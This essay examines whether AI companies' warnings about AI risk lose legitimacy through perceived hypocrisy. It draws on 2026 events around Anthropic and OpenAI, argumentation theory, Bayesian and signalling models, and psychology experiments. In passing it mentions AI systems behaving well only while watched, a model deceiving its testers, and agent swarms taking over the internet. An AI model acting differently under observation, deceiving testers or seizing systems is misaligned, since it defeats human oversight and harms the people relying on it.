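# How perceived hypocrisy affects the legitimacy of AI safety arguments

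## AI companies that warn about AI: the charge of hypocrisy

Perceived hypocrisy is an audience's judgment that a speaker's conduct contradicts the speaker's public advice or stated beliefs. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people most often make this judgment about the companies that build the most capable systems, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Leaders of both companies have said for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Both companies also race to build and sell more powerful models, so many listeners doubt the warnings. This doubt matters beyond the companies' reputations because much of the public hears the case for AI safety (testing dangerous models, regulating their makers or slowing their development) from these companies.

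In September 2026 the warnings and the business plans came out within days of each other. On the 12th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to accept whatever its rivals did; common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies; and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, a rare moment of agreement between rivals according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). Anthropic was meanwhile preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Footnotes to its filings disclosed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments,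 most of them stretching into the 2030s, according to *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI delayed its own listing, which it now expects in the first half of 2027, and is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately in the meantime (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

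In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks that request made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In a long essay of January 2026, he regretted that alarm about AI, which by his account peaked in 2023 and 2024, had given way to talk of opportunity. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's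 Treebeard, a tree that needs a full day to say hello. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within one fortnight around the same time, the two companies had each published warnings, released a flagship model and filed confidentially to go public. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that AI could indeed kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Amodei's call for a slower pace came four days after the resignation.

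### Three complaints under one name

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that week summed up the popular reaction with the question "Then why are you racing to build it?" The column added that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions on acceleration, critics take the warning for either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. Those are separate accusations, and people often mix in a third, about broken promises. Each requires different evidence and has a different answer.

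The simplest charge is that the company builds the technology it warns about. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, set Amodei's essay beside the $517 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic had agreed to buy in the eleven months through August. Four days after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that Altman and Hassabis had also endorsed it, and that nobody had yet named a model that would be delayed as a result.

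Such conduct need not contradict Amodei's advice, because he wants firms and governments to slow down together and did not ask any company to stop by itself. He argues that a careful developer who drops out either deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Similarly, a driver can want a lower speed limit and still keep up with the traffic. But this defence covers only steps that require coordination, and Anthropic could have postponed its share sale without anyone's help. The media scholar Karpf (2026) makes this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but ranks below his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

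A conflict of interest, unlike hypocrisy, is a stake, usually money or power, that gives a speaker a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. A maker of smoke alarms who has one in every room of his own house is consistent, but he still profits from other people's fear of fire. Critics say one way an AI company might profit from fear of AI is advertising, since a product that could endanger civilisation must be powerful. Quartz, for instance, read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

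The other is regulatory capture, the bending of rules to favour the firms they should restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing it, according to 杨's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*. Karpf is more specific. He writes that Amodei asks the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and supports only the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an edge. If he is right, the rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, though they might still be good rules.

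The remaining complaint is that the companies' promises are unreliable. Both have rewritten earlier safety pledges, loosening them in places, and Karpf expects Anthropic to treat Amodei's proposals as open to revision whenever they get in its way. This record gives good reason to doubt the companies' next promise but little reason to doubt their warnings about AI. If anything, it should add to the alarm, because a dangerous technology is more dangerous when the firms building it relax their own rules under pressure.

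Answering one of these complaints can leave the others unanswered. In November, Amodei addressed the charge of inconsistency directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He conceded that a company at the front of the field pulls others towards better practice but "also accelerates the field", and said that Anthropic had made mistakes and had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is thus close to what psychologists call an honest hypocrite, someone who condemns a behaviour and openly admits engaging in it. Such candour may soften the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the suspicion of self-interest. The same essay also outlines five principles for AI legislation, which anyone worried about regulatory capture would want to read closely.

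### Warnings and reassurances

The companies make two kinds of claim about risk, and a listener who simply trusts or distrusts the companies will treat both alike. Companies warn that AI, including their own, is or may become dangerous, and they reassure people that a given model, practice or plan is safe enough. Amodei has done both. In September he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

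Customers, regulators and investors all like to hear that a product is safe, so a company has reason to say so even when it is not sure. Selling a product that one calls safe is not hypocritical. The reasons to doubt the reassurance are the seller's stake and record.

A company's interest in issuing a warning is much harder to identify. The company gains if the warning works as advertising or leads to favourable rules, but warnings can also hurt it. Randall reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, as investors worried about the effects of an industry-wide slowdown. In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic to pause its IPO, citing the company's own "unusually direct public statements" that AI may be outrunning society's capacity to control it. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026), which quotes Levine's letter,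 leaves open whether those statements were sincere or a "stealth marketing campaign". Levine did not need to settle that question either, because he took the warning at face value and used it against the company.

These costs were evidently not ruinous, since the record share sale went ahead a month later. Gil Luria, an equity analyst whom Randall quotes, doubted that investors would mind the talk of slowing down unless the companies were "genuine" and gave up going public, buying more computing power and training more models.

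How much a company gives up matters because people often believe a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker, more readily than a convenient one. A warning that hurts the company would therefore be more credible than one that helps sell its product. Luria's list is in effect a set of costly signals, acts that a sincere speaker would take but an insincere one would consider too great a sacrifice.

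Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing is weak evidence of either sincere worry about safety or worry about the market, since either would have led him to postpone. He told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". But Ma (2026) also reported, in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, when markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply soon after their debut. Within days of the interview, Dina (2026) reported, in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, that the company was seeking private money at a valuation well above its last one.

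### True, credible, legitimate

Arguments about hypocrisy tend to confuse the truth, credibility and legitimacy of a claim. A claim is true if it fits the facts, credible to the extent that an audience considers the speaker competent and honest on the subject, and legitimate if people accept it as a proper input to public decisions. An audience can find a claim credible but not legitimate, which is almost exactly Karpf's position. He says that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulatory system, however good its leaders' intentions. Further proof of Amodei's sincerity would not change Karpf's mind, because he already believes Amodei is sincere.

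A claim can also be true and lack legitimacy. Chemists argued from 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, and they were right. Yet when the United States pressed for international limits in the 1980s, some Europeans suspected it of using an environmental scare to help American chemical companies, which they imagined had substitutes ready to sell. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described this suspicion in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. It didn't change the chemistry, but it affected whether European governments would treat the chemistry as a reason for a treaty or as a bargaining tactic in a trade dispute. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but doubt about who would gain had been an obstacle to acting on a true and urgent claim.

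Giving a claim less weight because of who makes it is called source discounting. It is hard to avoid with AI, because the public cannot easily check the claims for itself. Axios notes that staff at the big laboratories use new models for weeks before release and see the first training results of later ones months ahead. Much of the progress they warn about is therefore hidden from voters and officials. Outsiders also have mostly the company's word that an unreleased model is safe. One remedy is a third-party audit, in which a body outside the company examines its claims with access to the non-public evidence. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators of this kind, though Karpf doubts that such monitors can stay independent unless the government requires them.

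Two questions remain. The first is how much audiences discount a claim about risk when the speaker ignores their own advice or stands to profit, and whether they discount "our technology is dangerous" as heavily as "our model is safe." The second is what would let people judge either claim on the evidence, without first deciding whether they trust the company.

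## When a speaker's interests are a reason to doubt a warning

A speaker's interests matter only so far as listeners have to take the speaker's word. Listeners can examine the reasons in an argument for themselves, and those reasons are equally good or bad whoever gives them. In testimony, the speaker asks listeners to take a claim on trust. Suppose a mathematician with a grudge publishes a proof that a colleague's theorem is false. The grudge is irrelevant, because anyone with the training can check the proof. But it matters a great deal if the same mathematician reports that the colleague stole the theorem.

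The website Fallacy Files uses advertising to distinguish endorsements from arguments. A celebrity who endorses a product has usually been paid to do so, which lowers the endorsement's value as evidence, often to nothing. But an argument is no weaker because the person making it would gain from its acceptance. However, *The Role Of Arguer Credibility In Argument Evaluation* (1998) treats a dependable source's assertion as evidence that a listener should count alongside the reasons given. If the speaker loses credibility, the listener loses that extra evidence, but the reasons are as strong as before.

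Warnings about AI usually combine argument and testimony. For example, the claim that an AI system might learn to behave well only while people are watching rests partly on an argument. If training rewards the behaviour that evaluators see, a system that behaves well only under observation earns the same reward as one that always does. Anyone can look for a flaw in that reasoning. If a company adds that its unreleased model did exactly this in a private test, that is testimony until the company publishes enough detail for others to repeat the test. Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet relies heavily on testimony, because outsiders cannot see the newest models.

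Few listeners can check a technical argument themselves, so a speaker's character can bear on how far they should trust it. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, points out that an insincere or incompetent speaker can offer an argument that looks valid but uses cherry-picked evidence or skips the standard objections, which a newcomer to the field will not notice. Aikin calls the speaker's inconsistency "meta evidence" because it bears on whether the argument is likely to be good. The inconsistency is a reason to have someone else check the argument, and it matters little once someone competent has done so.

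### "You do it too"

Logicians call the reply "you do it too" a tu quoque, Latin for "you too". It is a kind of ad hominem argument, one that attacks the person instead of what the person said, and logic textbooks have traditionally classed it as a fallacy. The stock example is a child who is told by a parent that smoking is unhealthy and rejects the argument because the parent smokes. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, thinks whether this is a mistake depends on what the child concludes. The child is wrong to conclude that the case against smoking is worthless, because the parent could show pictures of diseased lungs, which are evidence whether or not the parent smokes. If the child only doubts that the parent is sincere, the child has a point, though the parent can answer it by explaining that nicotine is addictive and that several attempts to quit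 have failed.

Walton gives four questions for judging an attack of this kind, and AI companies fare better on some than on others. The first is whether the speaker really holds two conflicting commitments. Amodei called for a joint slowdown, so the conflict is less direct than the smoking parent's. The second is whether the speaker can explain the conflict. The companies cite their rivals, much as the parent cites addiction. The third is whether the speaker's case depends on credibility, which varies from claim to claim, as the example of the private test shows. The fourth is whether the critic concludes that the speaker's credibility is open to question or that the claim is false. Public argument about AI goes wrong most often on this last question, when critics move directly from "they don't act as if they believed it" to "it isn't true."

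Aikin adds three conditions that a charge of hypocrisy must meet before it counts against a speaker's sincerity. First, the speaker's circumstances must resemble those the advice is meant for. A child told to go to bed early may object that a parent stays up later, but adults need less sleep. Second, the conduct must be habitual. A vegetarian who once gave in and ate ribs was weak, but she may still fully believe what she says about meat. Third, the words and the conduct must be close in time. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago is not a hypocrite, because he has changed his mind. AI companies clearly meet the second and third conditions, since they routinely warn about AI while building it. The dispute is over the first condition, specifically whether advice to slow down together applies to a firm whose rivals have not agreed to slow down.

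Some charges of hypocrisy bear on the advice itself. If people with every means and motive to follow their own advice still don't, perhaps nobody can follow it. Aikin takes this version from the conservative writer Peter Schweizer, who used it against wealthy American liberals, and replies with the example of a train robbery. The passengers can overpower the robber if they all rush him, but he will shoot anyone who tries it alone. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" and stays in his seat is therefore no hypocrite. Aikin applies this to Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, whose critics often brought up his flights. He also uses the charge to support Gore's argument, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". If a man as rich, motivated and closely watched as Gore cannot avoid a large carbon footprint, that shows how dependent on carbon everyone is. Likewise, the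 smoking parent is fairly good evidence that smoking is addictive.

An AI company could make the same argument, saying that its failure to stop shows how strong the pressure to race is. But the train analogy leaves out money. The passenger who sits still gains nothing from the robbery, whereas the AI company brings in revenue and investment every month it carries on. Aikin's analogy therefore shows that a sincere company might keep building, but not that the pressure to race is why this company does, since the money would be reason enough.

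That second suspicion is about bias, which Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, separate from inconsistency. Critics who allege bias think a speaker's words fit their circumstances too well, while those who allege inconsistency think the two clash. A speaker can face both charges. Krabbe and Walton imagine Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company and joins a discussion of acid rain. If she calls the problem exaggerated, her opponent will mention her board seat, and if she calls it serious, her critics will ask why she works for a company that causes it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who noticed it.

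AI executives who speak about risk are in the same position as Wilma, the coal company director, because their reassurances look biased and their warnings look hypocritical. Krabbe and Walton do not conclude that either criticism is unfair. They say that each shifts a burden of proof onto Wilma, and that she must have some way of meeting it. She could concede that her company contributes to acid rain and describe what the board is doing about it. Or she could concede that people would expect a coal director to have her doubts, and point to an independent investigation that reached the same result. The fallacy is to treat the criticism as ending the discussion, whatever she says in reply.

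### How much weight a warning deserves

The size of the burden depends on how a speaker's interests affect what the speaker would say. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, makes this exact. The evidence here is the fact that the speaker made the statement, and its weight depends on how much likelier the speaker was to make it if it is true than if it is false:

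odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of the statement if there is danger ÷ chance of the statement if there is none)

This example uses invented numbers, which don't describe any real company. Of 1,000 new technologies, 200 are seriously dangerous, so a listener who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 0.2 chance of danger. A disinterested expert warns about 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and, mistakenly, about 10 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so a listener who hears this expert's warning should raise the probability of danger to 160 in 240, or 0.67.

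A company that profits from alarm might also warn about 80 per cent of the dangerous technologies, but if it warns about 60 per cent of the safe ones as well, it adds 480 false alarms. Its warning then raises the probability of danger only to 160 in 640, or 0.25. A company that loses money by warning might warn about only 40 per cent of the dangerous technologies and 2 per cent of the safe ones. Its warning raises the probability to 80 in 96, or 0.83, which is higher than after the disinterested expert's warning. A seller who wants the product to look safe might offer reassurance about 70 per cent of the dangerous technologies and 95 per cent of the safe ones, so the reassurance lowers the probability only from 0.20 to 0.16.

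| Speaker and statement (illustrative) | Chance of the statement if there is danger | Chance if there is none | Probability of danger afterwards (0.20 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert warns | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Company that profits from alarm warns | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Company that loses by warning warns | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Seller says the product is safe | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

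The warning from the company that profits from alarm is weak evidence, but it still raises the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.25. A warning from an interested speaker should lower that probability only if the speaker warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. A listener who is less worried after hearing an AI company's warning has therefore overcorrected. At most, bias alone can make the warning worthless as evidence, which happens when the speaker would say the same thing whatever the facts. Krabbe and Walton call the accusation that a speaker would do this "poisoning the well", and proving it takes much more than showing that the speaker stands to make money.

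Silence is also evidence. If the seller in the example declines to call a product safe, the probability of danger rises to 0.60, because a seller with nothing to hide would nearly always have said it was safe. Silence from the company that loses by warning lowers the probability only to 0.13, while silence from the disinterested expert lowers it to 0.05.

A real AI company could belong in either of the middle rows of the table, since its warnings can both help and hurt it. Suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 0.2 and thinks it equally likely that a given company profits or loses by warning. After one warning, that listener should raise the chance of danger to 0.33 and the chance that the company profits from alarm to 0.87. Companies that profit from alarm issue far more warnings, so any given warning probably came from one of them. A listener who started at 0.7 for danger would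 reach 0.82 for danger and only 0.72 for the profit motive. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes how a claim changes how reliable its source seems, while the source's reliability changes how much weight the claim gets. Two people can therefore hear the same warning from an AI executive, reason correctly, and move apart in their opinion of the executive's motives.

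### "If they believed it, they would stop"

The popular objection to AI companies' warnings relies on a reasonable kind of inference, from what people do to what they believe. If an engineer says that a bridge may collapse but drives her children over it every morning, people have reason to think she does not believe her own warning. Since she knows the bridge better than they do, her disbelief is also some evidence that the bridge is sound. But if the bridge is the only way out of a flooding town, her crossing it is much weaker evidence.

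If an AI company keeps building despite its own warning, that is a reason to doubt that it believes the warning, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely a sincere company would be to keep building too. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds are even that the company believes its warning, and that if it doesn't, it will keep building with probability 0.95. If it does believe the warning, it might still keep building because it thinks less careful rivals would otherwise lead. If the probability of that is 0.6, the fact that it keeps building lowers the chance that it believes the warning from 0.50 to 0.39. Someone who finds the race argument unconvincing will think a sincere company would rarely keep building. If that probability is only 0.1, the chance that the company believes its warning falls to 0.10.

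The two calculations assume the same company and the same conduct, and differ only in how strongly a company that believed its warnings would feel obliged to race. Such a company has that reason to keep building only if it expects rivals to continue without it, thinks its presence at the front makes the outcome safer, and doubts that stopping would persuade anyone else to stop. Outsiders can partly check these claims, for example by measuring how far behind the rivals are or comparing how the companies treat known risks. A critic who says "they would stop" is in effect rejecting at least one of the claims, and the argument would go better if critics said which.

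The race argument can excuse a company for building AI, but it can't make building a sign of sincerity, a limit its users seldom mention. At most, it shows that a company that believes its own warnings is just as likely to build as one that doesn't, in which case building is not evidence of what the company believes. Making the argument isn't evidence of sincerity either, because a company that thought its own warnings were nonsense could make the same argument.

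An act could raise the odds if a believer would be more likely to perform it and rivals' behaviour does not prevent it. Suppose that a believer would let outside evaluators into the company with a probability of 0.7, and a disbeliever, who expects only nuisance and embarrassment from them, with a probability of 0.2. Letting them in would then bring the chance of belief from 0.39 back up to 0.69. Anthropic's promise to accept evaluators is easier to make than to keep, so most of that gain has to wait until they start work.

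### What listeners can learn from interested speakers

The examples so far used a fixed rate of truth-telling for each kind of speaker. Economists and political scientists have studied where these rates come from by modelling speakers who choose their words knowing that listeners will discount what they say.

The simplest case is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can verify. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and be believed. If one's gain is the other's loss, the outcome is equivalent to what game theorists call babbling, in which the listener learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) covers the cases in between. There, the speaker cannot credibly report exactly what he knows, but he can report which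 of several broad ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges become narrower as the two parties' interests converge.

Their best-known example can be applied to AI. Suppose the level of danger is between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The public wants a response exactly as strong as the danger. A company knows the danger but wants a response 0.1 stronger, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. If it reported a figure, it would add 0.1, the public would subtract 0.1, the company would then add more, and the figure would soon mean nothing. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the public responds at 0.15, the midpoint of that range, and if it says "above", the public responds at 0.65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains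 nothing by lying. At any lower level it prefers the weaker response and at any higher level the stronger one, so it tells the truth.

If the company wanted a response only 0.02 stronger than the public did, it could convey five grades of danger. If it wanted one at least 0.25 stronger, it could convey nothing about the danger. The grades also cover unequal ranges. When the company biased towards alarm reports low danger, the public learns that the danger lies within a band 0.3 wide, but when it reports high danger, the band is 0.7 wide. For a company biased towards calm, the widths are reversed, so its alarms are rarer and more precise than its reassurances.

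Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) uses this kind of asymmetry to show that a rational decision maker sometimes does better to consult a source that shares his leaning than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser known to like military action recommends against an attack, the president learns that the plan looks bad even to someone who wanted it to look good, which a neutral adviser could not tell him. The jump to 0.60 when the seller declines to reassure is an example of the same effect. This kind of inference works only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans, and nobody is sure which way AI companies lean when they issue warnings.

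*Democracy's Continuing Dilemma* (Lupia and McCubbins, 2019) returns to the subject of Lupia and McCubbins's book *The Democratic Dilemma*, which argued that citizens can make reasonable choices without knowing much, provided that they can tell whom to believe. According to the book, without outside conditions that encourage honesty, a listener will learn only from a speaker who seems both knowledgeable and on the listener's side. A common interest can be replaced by a penalty for lying, a real chance that someone will verify the statement, or something the speaker visibly gives up to make it. Few people doubt that AI companies know their subject, but many doubt whose side they are on, so whether people learn from the companies' warnings depends mostly on these substitutes.

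Penalties make a warning more credible only if they punish exaggerating the danger. A company selling shares risks lawsuits if its prospectus hides a danger but risks very little if it lists too many, so legal liability does little to deter unnecessary warnings. Verification is more promising, and rivalry between experts may also help. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments in *Nothing But the Truth?*, two experts with opposing interests advised people playing jurors. The experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions, although game theory had predicted that the contest would not produce the truth. The improvement was larger when the experimenters added penalties for lying or a threat of verification.

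Much depends on whether a speaker can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything, with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie, and treats most real situations as falling between the two. As an example of verifiable disclosure, suppose an incorruptible examiner gave every AI company a safety score, and each company could choose only whether to publish it. The company with the best score would publish. Customers would then assume that the silent companies had lower scores, so the company with the second-best score would publish to avoid being grouped with the rest. The same reasoning would apply to each company in turn, until customers took silence to mean the lowest score. This reasoning fails if customers don't know that the scores exist, or if a company can plausibly say that nobody has tested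 its model yet.

The remaining substitute is cost, which is easy to misunderstand. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains costly signals with the economist Michael Spence's model of education. Employers can see diplomas but not ability. If study is easier for able people, they can get more education than less able people would find worthwhile, and the diploma then identifies ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which different kinds of people send different signals. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same signal, so it is uninformative. Sobel also gives the example of a warranty, which a firm can offer more cheaply if its goods rarely break.

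A gesture is evidence of honesty only if it is harder for a dishonest speaker to make than for an honest one, so an expensive gesture can be worthless as a signal if everyone can afford it equally well. A large budget for safety research would be weak evidence of sincerity if it also attracted talented staff and good publicity, because an insincere company would want those too. For reassurances, the nearest thing to a warranty is an unlimited promise to pay for the harm a model causes, since only a company that expects little harm would expect to pay little. Sobel also notes that signalling wastes resources. In the standard model, everyone except the lowest type spends something to avoid being mistaken for a lower one, and ends up worse off than if the audience had known the truth. A sincere AI company therefore has a selfish reason to prefer inspection to expensive gestures.

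### What norms against hypocrisy are for

People condemn hypocrisy even when they object to neither the words nor the deed. Many people who mocked Al Gore as a hypocrite saw nothing wrong with big houses or private travel. Good words also don't make up for bad deeds. An employer who denounces racism and then turns away black applicants seems worse for having denounced it. Some philosophers explain both reactions by arguing that the norm against hypocrisy keeps a community's moral talk honest.

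Their model is a signalling game. A vegan organisation has a comfortable job to fill and wants a committed vegan. Some applicants are sincere and others love meat. An applicant gains 1 from being hired and 0 otherwise. The organisation gains 1 from hiring a sincere vegan, 0 from hiring a pretender, and something in between, say 0.6, from leaving the post empty. If applicants can claim to be vegans without giving anything up, they all will, and the organisation will learn nothing from the claim. It will hire only if it already thought that more than 60 per cent of applicants were sincere, and it will then sometimes hire a pretender.

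Suppose the community punishes people who fail to live by what they profess, so that a pretender faces an expected punishment *c*, on a scale where the job is worth 1. If *c* is below 1, pretenders still gain by lying. If it is above 1, they stop claiming to be vegans, the sincere applicants lose nothing, and the organisation can believe what applicants tell it. Even a one-in-five chance of exposure is enough if exposure hurts more than five times as much as the job is worth. Reputation matters more to some people than to others, so any real punishment will deter only some of the pretenders. Punishing people also burdens the community, so it will not want to raise *c* without limit.

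The model also accounts for the honest hypocrite. Someone who says "eating meat is wrong, and I still do it" has sent no false signal about her conduct, so she has not broken the norm. Experiments confirm that people judge honest hypocrites more gently.

The game's implications for AI companies depend on the kind of statement a company makes. A company that calls itself the careful one and says it will put safety before profit is making the same sort of claim as the job applicants. It wants employees, customers and regulators to cooperate with it because of commitments they can't see. If its conduct then shows that the commitments were hollow, public anger serves the norm's purpose. But "this technology is dangerous" is a claim about the technology, and it can be useful even if the speaker isn't a good person, as long as the speaker is informed and not lying.

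Punishing that second kind of statement penalizes companies that warn and spares those that build the same technology without mentioning danger, since silent companies can't be accused of hypocrisy. Companies that warn anyway become more believable, for the same reason that a warning that loses money is more believable than one that makes money. But other companies that would have warned truthfully will keep quiet, and they are among the few with a close view of the danger. In the numerical example, the company that loses by warning fails to mention 120 of the 200 dangerous technologies.

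The norm is also easy to abuse. Political opponents usually accuse each other of hypocrisy to do damage, not because they care about honest moral talk. Defenders of the functional account reply that the accusation may deter other pretenders whatever the accuser's motive, as a fine deters speeding even if the traffic officer only wants to meet a quota. That is a fair point, but it holds only if the accusation is accurate. Scientific American adds that charges of hypocrisy, as commonly used, tend to cut short any examination of what the hypocrite said.

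### When discounting is a mistake

Discounting a warning because of its source makes sense when the source's word is most of the evidence. If a smoke alarm maker cites the fire service's figures for deaths at home, customers can check them, and once they have, his financial interest no longer matters. Similarly, an AI company might publish an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, along with the code. If an outside team reruns the experiment and gets the same result, the company's interests can't have determined what that team found, though it is still worth asking whether they influenced which experiments the company published. People may still discount the warning even if they understand this. The philosopher Yap argues that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack effective even on listeners who recognise that it is irrelevant.

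Doubting a company's warning is also no reason to doubt everyone who agrees with it. In the example, the warning from the company that profits from alarm raised the probability of danger to 0.25. If the disinterested expert then gives the same warning for his own reasons, the probability rises to 0.73, and nearly all of the total increase comes from the expert's warning. Someone who dismisses the danger because "that's what the AI companies want you to think" is ignoring the expert as well as the company. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two academic pioneers of the field, signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the chief executives, and the executives' motives are no reason to ignore the two scientists.

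The agreement has to be independent. Two companies that profit from alarm would together raise the probability only to 0.31, even if they decided separately to issue a warning. If they share a lobbyist or copy each other's marketing, the second warning adds almost nothing. Scientists are not fully independent of one another either, since they read the same papers and may depend on the same companies for data. It matters most whether each speaker would have kept quiet if there were no danger.

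Discounting a statement because of the speaker's interests can be backwards when the statement goes against those interests. Critics who believe that AI companies will say anything to sell their products should be most suspicious of the companies' reassurances, and should take a company most seriously when it says something that would put customers off. A warning about the end of civilisation can double as an advertisement, but a warning that the model now on sale invents facts, leaks private data or ignores its instructions gives customers a reason to buy from someone else.

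## Experiments on advocates who do not practise what they preach

In the vegan hiring game, punishing hypocrites makes sense because pretenders would otherwise profit from false claims. Psychologists have tested whether real people resent hypocrites for that reason, and whether the resentment extends to the hypocrite's advice. In most of their experiments, participants read a short story, or vignette, about someone who recommends or condemns a behaviour, and a randomly chosen group learns that this person does the opposite. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them must come from what they read. The speakers in these stories are friends, politicians, celebrities and scientists, never AI companies.

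### Why people resent hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, proposed that hypocrites anger people by falsely signalling their own virtue. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five online studies. In the first, 619 people read four stories about possible doping on a track team, cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project, and infidelity by a member of a hiking club. In each story, somebody condemned the wrongdoing in conversation. The researchers varied whether the person condemning it was the character participants later rated, and whether participants learned how that character behaved. Condemning the wrongdoing made a character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when participants knew nothing about the character's own conduct. In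 the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than directly saying "I don't do that" did.

The third study, with 451 people, compared characters who did the same wrong after saying different things about it. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Becky says that this is morally wrong (the hypocrite), says that she doesn't do it herself (the liar), or gives no opinion. Shortly afterwards she downloads music illegally. In other stories, characters dodge jury duty, ignore a mother's phone call or waste paper. On a combined rating of qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness, the characters who had given no opinion averaged about 45, the liars 36 and the hypocrites 32.

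Hypocrites came out worse than liars, but not by much. Cohen's *d* measures such gaps by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap between liars and silent wrongdoers had a *d* of 0.57, and the gap between hypocrites and liars only 0.26. In a later replication with 338 people, the gap between hypocrites and liars shrank to 0.08, which could easily be chance, though a sample of that size would often miss a gap as small as the original one. In both samples hypocrites scored 12 to 13 points below silent wrongdoers. The safer conclusion is that people find hypocrisy about as bad as lying.

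The fourth study tested honest hypocrites, who admitted to sometimes doing what they condemned. Participants thought no worse of these characters than of people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different but equally serious wrong, and participants did not forgive them. Jordan and her colleagues conclude that confession helps only because it cancels the false impression that the condemnation gives.

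If they are right, AI companies should escape much of the resentment, since people who hear a warning from OpenAI or Anthropic know that the company builds AI. The warning could still mislead them about how carefully the company builds it, which outsiders can't see. The fourth study also suggests a limit to candour, because honest hypocrites did only as well as silent wrongdoers. A company that admits its part in the race might at best be regarded as well as a rival that builds the same models and warns nobody.

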